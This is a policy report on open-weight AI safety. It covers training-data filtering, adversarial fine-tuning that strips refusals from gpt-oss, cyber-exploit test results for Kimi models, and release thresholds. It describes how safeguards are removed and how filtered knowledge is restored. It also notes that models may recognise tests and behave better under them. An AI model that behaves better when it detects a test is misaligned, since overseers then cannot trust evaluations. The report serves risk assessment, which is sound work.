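Filtering may have worked less well for gpt-oss than for the models in *Deep Ignorance* for several reasons. A filter made for one model's training documents may miss hazardous ones in another's. OpenAI also focused the training data on science, mathematics and code, which left the models a lot of ordinary biology to reason from. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, against 6.9 billion for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and may have learned more from whatever the filter missed. Some of OpenAI's tests also let a fine-tuned gpt-oss browse the web, where it could look up what the filter had removed.

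### Looking up what the filter removed

Filtering limits the dangerous information a model learns in training, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) found that filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A host can screen the documents that its search tool returns, but someone with the weights can connect the model to any collection of documents.

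Newer models also accept much longer prompts. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts up to a million tokens, so a user could give it a hundred scientific papers of about 10,000 tokens each in one prompt, without any fine-tuning.

This limit matters less when the dangerous text is hard to find. The user or the model has to work out what to search for, and some details may not be public. A model trained on little material about a subject is also less likely to detect errors or missing steps in a source. Searching the public web may leave records with search companies, while using a private model does not. Filtering therefore probably protects better against a novice asking vague questions than against a specialist who already has the right papers. But even novices get more help as models become better at finding and reading sources without guidance.

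### Broad subjects, narrow topics and tendencies

Experiments so far suggest that the effects of filtering last longer when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering does not give the same durable protection against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests, or, citing Wei and colleagues (2025), against knowledge of more specialised scientific topics.

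A likely reason is that a narrow topic depends on related knowledge that the filter leaves in place. Restoring a whole field requires training the model on many facts and how they fit together, but a small set of documents may be enough to restore one topic within a field the model has already learned. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained fit this explanation, since they had already learned how proteins behave in general and regained the missing ability with little further training.

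The material developers most want to remove may be narrow, such as the methods for making a particular weapon, but they may have to remove much of the surrounding science as well to make the protection last. Nobody has established how much they would need to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter removed only a part of biology, and models trained on the remaining data still withstood a long attack, so lasting protection doesn't always require removing an entire science.

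Tendencies are even harder to filter out. For example, a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a scam email in the same style. Even if a developer deleted every known scam from the training data, the model would still learn how banks write to their customers.

The strongest evidence for filtering concerns biology, but much of the recent growth in misuse has been in other areas. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports steep growth in misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. It calls for shared filters that keep child abuse images out of training data, and for separate methods that remove a model's ability to undress people in photographs, with safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Both are needed because an image generator can combine things it learned separately. Filtering also offers little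 protection against offenders who already have abuse images, since they can train a model on those images themselves.

### Knowledge that serves attack and defence

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A company with a hundred known bugs has to decide which to fix first, so it needs to know which ones an intruder could use. The most convincing test is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the bug. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

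Ordinary programming data makes filtering harder. Many people use language models to write and repair software, so a developer can't leave out text about code. But a discussion of why a program crashes can help one reader fix the fault and another exploit it.

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, seems to reflect this difficulty. It lists training data filters among its priorities for biological and chemical weapons and for child safety, but not for cyber misuse. Its priorities there are harder tests of models' ability to carry out attacks, tools that favour defenders, faster patching and better monitoring.

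A developer could instead try to remove material on writing malicious software while keeping material on finding flaws. Similarly, China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). These topics are hard to separate in training data because finding a flaw is usually the first step towards exploiting it.

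### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much cyber ability can remain after a developer tries to filter it out. During training, Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rise steadily, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the rise to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

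Moonshot then used its own test to compare the released model with a version trained the same way but without the removals. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test in detail. Its tasks recreate real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to take control of the program in an isolated environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the previous Kimi model and a rival.

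| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Without the filtering, it would have risen by 57.2, so the filtering cut the rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

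That may understate the effect, because three attempts push the scores of strong models close to 100%. Suppose, as a simplification, that every task is equally hard and each attempt is independent. A model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt then succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability

score = 1 − (1 − p)³

On this assumption, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 13% for K3, 42% for the released K3.1 Pro and 54% for the unfiltered version. Filtering would then have removed more than a quarter of the rise, 12 points out of just over 40. This is only a rough correction, because real tasks vary in difficulty. On either measure, the released K3.1 Pro is still much better at writing exploits than K3.

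The filtering made more difference to Kimi's position among open models. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points, while the released version scored 4.7 points below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also says that Kimi remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The filtering may have succeeded by that standard, but an open model can meet the standard while its attacking ability keeps rising, as long as its rivals' abilities rise too.

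Moonshot's method also differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data and trained each model from scratch. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot filtered the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, so K3.1 Pro most likely kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining. Leaving material out of later training can stop a model from gaining a skill, but it does little to remove one the model already has.

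The published comparison also doesn't cover tampering. Antipov points out that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost skill, and that Moonshot has offered no independent evidence that the reduction lasts. Training material for this is probably easier to find than material on biological weapons, because security researchers publish many of the flaws they find. The main obstacle may be the hardware needed to fine-tune a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

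Many attackers would have no reason to alter the model. When AISI tested the released version of Kimi in December 2026, it did not refuse any of the cyber tasks, and the testers did not have to alter it. On one small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, and neither model completed the attack on the hardest one, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

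AISI's results can't show how much the filtering helped, because the institute compared Kimi with other companies' models and not with the unfiltered version. They do give some outside support for Moonshot's claim that Kimi improved greatly between versions. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had found K3 significantly below the newest closed models in early cyber tests (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

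### Dangerous skills from harmless data

Most of Kimi's improvement on the exploit test remained after the security data was filtered out. Moonshot believes this is because general training in programming, finding errors and carrying out long tasks also makes a model better at hacking. Another possible explanation is that the filter missed a lot of security material. Moonshot's two scores fit both explanations. If Moonshot is right, a better filter would not help much, because the remaining skill comes from data that Moonshot wants to keep.

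The test also favours general skill over stored knowledge. The model receives the vulnerable code and a hint, so it has to analyse the code and keep trying until something works rather than recall the flaw. A question about a dangerous pathogen, by contrast, may be impossible to answer without recalling a particular fact. This difference may explain much of the gap between the biology and cybersecurity results.

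Models can also learn facts that no training document states. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. A filter for documents that name the city would have found none.

Nobody knows how often a model could work out dangerous knowledge this way. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance when the prompt left out the answer options, so at that size they apparently could not reconstruct much of the missing knowledge. A model hundreds of times larger might reconstruct more.

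Scale also makes a filter's mistakes more serious. The hypothetical filter that caught 95% of hazardous documents left 25,000 of them in the training data. On a similar collection ten times the size, it would leave 250,000. It would have to catch 99.5% to get back to 25,000, and might have to catch even more if a larger model learned more from each document. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. The small-model experiments give some reason for optimism, but the largest of those models was tiny by current standards.

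Larger collections are also more varied. A blocklist of English technical terms won't catch the same facts in Russian or Chinese, and a text filter can't read a diagram. A paragraph on how a toxin acts may be harmless in a medical textbook but dangerous in a guide to poisoning people, and a filter that checks only the words has to keep or remove both.

### What filtering costs

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who would have used it well. A public-health laboratory might choose an open-weight model because it can't send patients' data to an outside company. If the developer has filtered out much of the training data about pathogens, the laboratory gets less help from the model. A company that hosts a model could offer a fuller version to verified experts, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file.

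Filtering also makes models less useful to cybersecurity defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that seldom get a proper security review, but these organisations get the filtered model too. Moonshot says that ordinary programming did not suffer, but neither Antipov nor Maier gives figures for defensive work with and without filtering, so we don't know how much defenders lose. Filtering also limits some safety research, because researchers can't study how to control dangerous knowledge in a model that doesn't have it.

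The weaknesses of filtering also reduce its burden on legitimate users. A laboratory can put the missing papers in the prompt or fine-tune the model on its own library, just as an attacker could. Legitimate experts will often find this easier than attackers do, because they know which papers matter and can get them openly. But a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software may not have the time or skill to do it.

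A bad filter can be very expensive to correct. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, so repeating the run at a few dollars an hour would cost several million dollars. Developers can test a filter on small models first, but the results may not hold for the large one. They can also filter only the later stages of training, as Moonshot did. Mistakes are then cheaper to correct, but the model keeps what it learned in pretraining.

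For an open-weight model, filtering too little is usually a worse mistake than filtering too much. The developer can add missing material through further training, even after release, but can't remove dangerous knowledge from copies that people have already downloaded.

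## How should a model be tested before its weights are released?

A developer can't take back dangerous knowledge after releasing a model's weights, so it needs to find out beforehand what other people could get from the model. Most developers test the version they are about to release. That makes sense for a closed model, because users can only use that version, but people who download an open-weight model can modify it.

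In 2025 OpenAI asked its larger gpt-oss model long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy scored higher than human experts, whose level OpenAI put at roughly 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that reports these results, criticises the practice in earlier open releases of estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

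A worst-case evaluation tests what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. Without one, a developer may approve a model that passes its tests but would fail them once someone modified it.

### A procedure in five steps

Current proposals for testing open-weight models can be combined into one procedure:

1. Choose a specific threat, such as an attack on a company's network, and decide who would carry it out.
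2. Estimate what that person or group could get from the model after modifying it.
3. Compare this with what they could already get from existing models and other tools.
4. Allow a margin for whatever the tests may have missed.
5. Decide whether to release the weights, delay them, limit who gets them or keep the model closed.

Developers often leave the adversary vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing the adversary by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model could be harmless in the hands of a student with a laptop and a free weekend but dangerous in the hands of a criminal gang with rented servers and a year to spend, which differs from the student on all six attributes. It also proposes that developers write the description down before testing, much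 as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then pick an adversary who makes the model seem safe.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of adversary. Ordinary users rely on bypass tools that others have published, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and the best-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to a developer's. Because altered copies spread, the person who misuses a model may have very different abilities from the person who modified it. A developer worried about novices making biological weapons should assume that an expert has already modified the model but the user has only a novice's laboratory skills.

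The choice of test also depends on the adversary. Developers mainly use automated question sets, expert red teaming and uplift trials, in which researchers compare people who use the model with people who don't. Developers can quickly run automated tests on many altered copies of a model. Uplift trials come closer to measuring how much the model would help a novice, but they need volunteers and time.

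### Comparing the model with what already exists

The third step is to estimate the marginal risk of the release. Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-part method for this in 2024. An analyst names the threat, describes how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The same researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this method and found that only one had completed all six parts.

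They also worked through two examples. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They found that open models added considerable risk in the making of sexual images without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned image model lets someone with no skill make them of a specific person, often on an ordinary laptop or phone.

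The first result holds up poorly now, because it depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Since then, both closed and open models have become far better at writing exploits. An estimate of marginal risk therefore holds only for a particular date, even though a released model stays available for years.

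In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by comparison with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. But judging each release this way doesn't stop small increases from adding up, and each release raises the baseline permanently. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on a test of dangerous ability, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most three points more than the best open model so far. After ten releases, the best open model could score 60 without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 45 would have stopped the sixth release.

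Wallace and colleagues see the same danger in their own method, and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. An absolute limit is harder to agree on, because somebody has to decide how much ability is too much. Developers may also fairly object that holding back a single model does little good when a rival is about to release one just as capable, but if every developer accepts that reasoning, nothing limits the total risk.

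The result also depends on the comparison model. A closed model with the same ability is only a partial substitute for an open one, because its host's safeguards stop some misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards stop all of it. A careful tester would estimate what an attacker can get from the closed model with its safeguards on.

A good estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not compare the added risk with the benefits of release, or include what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed.

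### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible because anyone who could build an equivalent model would gain much less from the release.

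The researchers first trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They next tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to answer specialist questions, find mistakes in laboratory protocols and make better use of a web browser. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

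In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of its closed model o3 that had no refusal training. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the most capable, though some leads were within the margin of error |
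| Biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology training helped substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the modified model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task closer to practical work than answering written questions.

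The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one working inside a live network would probably be noticed.

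These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. The researchers accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but concluded that it did not significantly advance what was already possible.

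OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is fairly convincing, because the method made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so it underestimated what an adversary could do with them. When it tested the ordinary release version of gpt-oss without a browser, another open model usually scored about as well or better.

The evidence on absolute risk is weaker. The researchers say that their training sets were small, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that an adversary might gain more by putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Each of these could make the true worst case more dangerous than the one measured. OpenAI also set the High threshold and judged o3 against it. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, it had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the margin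 below the threshold may have been small.

### The government test of Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its developer releases the weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The institutes estimated that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The table combines the institutes' results with the leading US models' ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

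| | GLM-5.2, best open model in June | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

An average of 17 steps may overstate how close Kimi came to finishing because, according to TechInformed, later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. But Kimi did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

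One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how reliable the model is, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Retrying is also fairly cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46 at advertised prices, so ten would cost about $460.

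Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals probably hid little of what the shipped version could do. Testing that version could still have missed abilities that further training would bring out. The institutes' report describes no attempt to train Kimi for hacking, and they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI had said a week earlier that its standard set-up probably slightly underestimates what open models can do. Kimi's scores are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of its abilities than as a worst case.

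Whether Kimi K3 added risk depends on which model in the table it is compared with. It was far behind the leading US models, but the institutes had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and members of the public have to get past the safeguards first. K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. That was a real increase in capability for an attacker who couldn't get past a host's safeguards.

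The assessment made no recommendation about release, and Moonshot then published the weights. Four days would have left very little time to change the plan. Later releases also show how quickly marginal increases build up. GLM-5.2 came out in June, K3 in July and the much more capable K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

### Audits with full access to the weights

An outside tester who can only send prompts sees only the behaviour those prompts elicit. Tse and colleagues explain that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. An auditor with the weights can also modify the model as an adversary might and examine its internal activity. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that audits of open-weight models require full access.

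Access to a model's internals is becoming more important because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and its written answers may not show this. Its internals give an auditor another source of evidence, although nobody can yet read a large model's internal activity reliably enough to certify that it is safe.

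Once the weights are public, anyone can do a full-access audit, but the findings come too late to affect the release. Before release, auditors depend on the developer for access. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI modified the model and SecureBio helped test the result, so outsiders checked the scores but relied on OpenAI's effort to make the model dangerous. A more independent audit would let the outside group modify the model, with enough computing power to match the chosen adversary's.

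A developer might object to an audit because the auditor could leak the weights. This objection is serious for a closed model and weaker for one the developer intends to publish anyway, but it becomes serious again if the audit finds the model too dangerous to release. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines.

### Why the danger threshold is lower for open release

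After testing, a developer needs a threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which it will not release the weights. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argue that this threshold should be lower for an open model than for a closed one. They consider the model's abilities, who might misuse it, the conditions in which people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Open release increases the risk from misusers and from running conditions, because every kind of adversary gets access at once and can run the model without a host's controls.

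They recommend an overall judgment and don't attach numbers to the adjustment. As an invented example of how it could work, suppose experts decide that a hosted model becomes too dangerous when it scores 70 on a test of cyberattack skills. The developer of an open model expects that an adversary could add 10 points by fine-tuning it. The developer allows another 5 points for errors in the test, and 10 more because it won't be able to stop misuse after release. It would hold back any model that scores above 45 before any such fine-tuning.

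A developer that has tested a modified copy shouldn't subtract the fine-tuning gain again, so its limit for that copy would be 55, not 45. A good worst-case evaluation therefore removes one reason for caution and may allow the release of a model that a cruder rule would block. The other two reasons remain, because even a perfect measurement of ability would not give the developer control over the people who use the model.

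Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: green, yellow and red. A green model is acceptable even after malicious modification, so the developer can release the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. A yellow model's risks are tolerable only with extra measures, such as opening access in stages. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to be red after release, only wider responses remain, such as removing it from hosting platforms and strengthening defences.

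The threshold for safe release can also change. Better software security or DNA screening would make the same model less dangerous, and Tse and colleagues suggest that open models can strengthen defences. This lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers. A developer that counts on future defences to justify a release risks other people's safety, since those defences may arrive too late.

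The framework compares open models with the best closed ones, so it is open to the same objection as marginal risk. Open models that exceed the best closed ones need the most demanding tests, while those well below them need only simplified tests, which saves small developers from expensive work. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that counts as well below them in 2027 could be more dangerous than the leading models of 2025. Tse and colleagues partly address this by telling developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

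It is also unclear who should set the thresholds. A developer that sets its own has an interest in passing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, which would at least let outsiders check whether a developer had met them. So far, such limits appear mainly in companies' own safety policies, and nobody knows whether companies will keep to them under commercial pressure.

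### Few developers publish worst-case tests

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most technical reports for such models did not cover tampering.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which don't account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", a set of practices meant to fit those risks. They also checked how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

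Both reviews predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so their findings may be slightly out of date. However, the comparison Moonshot published for K3.1 Pro did not cover tampering.

Cost is probably part of the explanation. Few small developers can afford to imitate an adversary with a million-dollar budget. But the largest developers can, and a company that spends far more than that on training a model has little excuse not to spend it on finding out how dangerous the model could become. A developer may also prefer not to publish a result that makes its product look dangerous, especially if its competitors publish nothing.

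Developers have no agreed method for testing a model before releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve their scores on ordinary tests. Two developers could also both report a worst-case evaluation even if one spent a few dollars on it and the other spent a million. A useful report would state what adversary the developer assumed, how much effort went into the test and which models were used for comparison, so that readers could tell such evaluations apart.

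### What testing cannot settle

A worst-case evaluation covers only the modifications that the testers try. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but people can also change a model's behaviour by merging it with other models or compressing it. Even within fine-tuning, trying every combination of data and settings would take far too much computing power, and nobody yet knows which attacks are worth testing. If no attack raises the score above a certain level, the result therefore shows only that these testers did not exceed that level with the budget they had.

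Future tools are harder to account for because they don't exist when the developer tests the model. The gpt-oss researchers gave their model a browser and a command line. By the following year, an attacker could connect the same weights to better software for planning long tasks, or use them alongside a stronger model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning made a model much more capable than advertised. A developer can repeat its tests as tools improve, and Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's tools or training change materially. But once a model has been released, the developer can only use new results to warn defenders.

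Some threats won't be tested for because nobody has thought of them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks. Testing in more subjects helps, as does letting outsiders with different expertise look for problems, but neither can show that every threat has been identified.

One successful attack is enough to show that a model can be dangerous, but testers who find no danger may simply have used poor prompts. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. Anthropic could keep monitoring that model and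 change its safeguards later. The developer of an open model with the same uncertain results would have to decide before publishing the weights how much uncertainty about the model's safety to impose on others.

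## Which controls suit closed, partly open and fully open release?

A developer unsure how dangerous its model is can choose a release option between keeping it closed and publishing the weights. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, arranges the options from fully closed systems, through staged release and several kinds of hosted access, to downloadable and fully open models.

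In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman and colleagues argued that the release category alone doesn't determine who can use a model. People also need the computing power to run it and the skill to operate it, and it has to suit their purpose. By this standard, a hosted model can be more accessible than an open one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Subscriptions to the hosted version started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A novice could use the hosted version far more easily, but Z.ai could also monitor their use and close the account.

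### Controls at each level of access

| Level of access | Filtering of training data | Testing before release | Monitoring by the developer | Revocation | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak: most outsiders see only replies to prompts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, including versions that customers might train | Yes, including customers' training data | Yes | Moderate: outsiders can also test how training changes the model |
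| Gated download | Yes | Yes, including modified copies | Little beyond a list of recipients | On paper only: the recipient still has the file | Strong, but only for approved recipients |
| Public weights | Yes | Yes, including modified copies | No, unless a company running the model shares information | No | Strong: anyone can examine the weights |
| Public weights, data and code | Yes, and outsiders can check the result | Yes, including modified copies | No, unless a company running the model shares information | No | Strongest: anyone can also examine how the developer made the model |

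Filtering and testing apply in every row because the developer does both while it still has the only copy of the model. Monitoring and revocation depend on the developer's servers, so they mostly stop working once anyone else has the file. The developer therefore loses the most control in moving from hosted fine-tuning to gated download. Technically, a gated download is much closer to public release than to a hosted service, though it may look like a cautious compromise.

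The main safety argument for openness is that outside scrutiny increases as the developer's control decreases. But the upstream measures also have to be more demanding further down the table, where testing has to cover modified copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that full openness, which includes publishing the data and code, gives attackers more to work with as well as making research easier to reproduce. For example, a developer that published the documents its filter had removed would supply the material needed to restore the missing knowledge. It could instead publish only the filtered dataset.

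### Why closed models need upstream measures too

The developer of a closed model has every control in the table but still has reasons to use data filtering and worst-case testing. Users get past hosted safeguards. Many hosts also sell fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can use it to override a model's guardrails even though the weights never leave the host. The host can inspect customers' training data, but Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem.

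Somebody could also steal the weights. A thief would have the same file that an open-weight developer gives away, without the filters and logs around the hosted version. Data filtering and any tamper resistance in the weights would be the only safeguards left. Fewer people might get access to the model through theft than through publication, since the thief may want to keep it private. But the developer might not notice the theft, and then couldn't warn anyone.

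Despite these reasons, upstream measures can differ between closed and open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The developer of a closed model with such checks can reasonably leave more dangerous knowledge in it, if the developer protects the weights well and can tell experts from impostors.

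Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate a break-in after leading American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Staged release as a procedure

Staged release means widening access step by step, with checks between the steps. The developer has to decide who gets access first, what to monitor at each stage, and what finding would stop it from widening access further, because without a stopping condition the stages only delay the release.

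The AI company Thinking Machines published a policy of this kind, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in July 2026, shortly after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The policy proposes that a developer always choose the most open option the evidence supports. The table follows the policy's stages, but the table's stopping points are illustrations because the company had not yet written its own.

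| Who gets access | What the developer can learn | What might stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders, through a hosted service | Which flaws the model finds in widely used software | Serious flaws remain unpatched |
| Selected defenders, with hosted fine-tuning | Which defensive tools they can build, and which skills training adds | A little training adds a dangerous skill |
| Selected safety researchers, with access to the model's internals | How easily safeguards come off, and what the model can do without them | A modified copy exceeds the developer's danger threshold |
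| The public, through a monitored service | How people try to misuse the model | The host's filters are stopping serious misuse that would otherwise succeed |

Thinking Machines says these stages don't have to lead to public weights. It argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness, because users can train a model on their own data and choose the training method while the host can still monitor and revoke access. It also acknowledges that people can do more harm with such a service than with one that only answers prompts. The company has a commercial interest in this stage because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, but the technical point is sound.

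Early access also lets defenders fine-tune models into security and safety tools. Thinking Machines gives the example of a team that fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws and won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. OpenAI built safety filters by fine-tuning gpt-oss. Most work of this kind would be impossible if the developer only let people send prompts and receive replies.

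Monitoring a hosted stage gives a developer limited information about the risks of open release. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open release will usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the model. That exposes the public to some of the harm the stage is meant to prevent. A stricter service would be safer, but the developer would learn less from it. A criminal who knows that the weights will be out in two weeks also has a good reason to wait for them, so seeing little misuse during the trial is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

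Thinking Machines released the Inkling models mainly because it found them no more dangerous than open models already available. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, and these did no better on tests of dangerous skills than existing open models. That was a more serious test than most developers report. But OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only training its copies to comply, so its results are weaker evidence of what a well-funded adversary could achieve.

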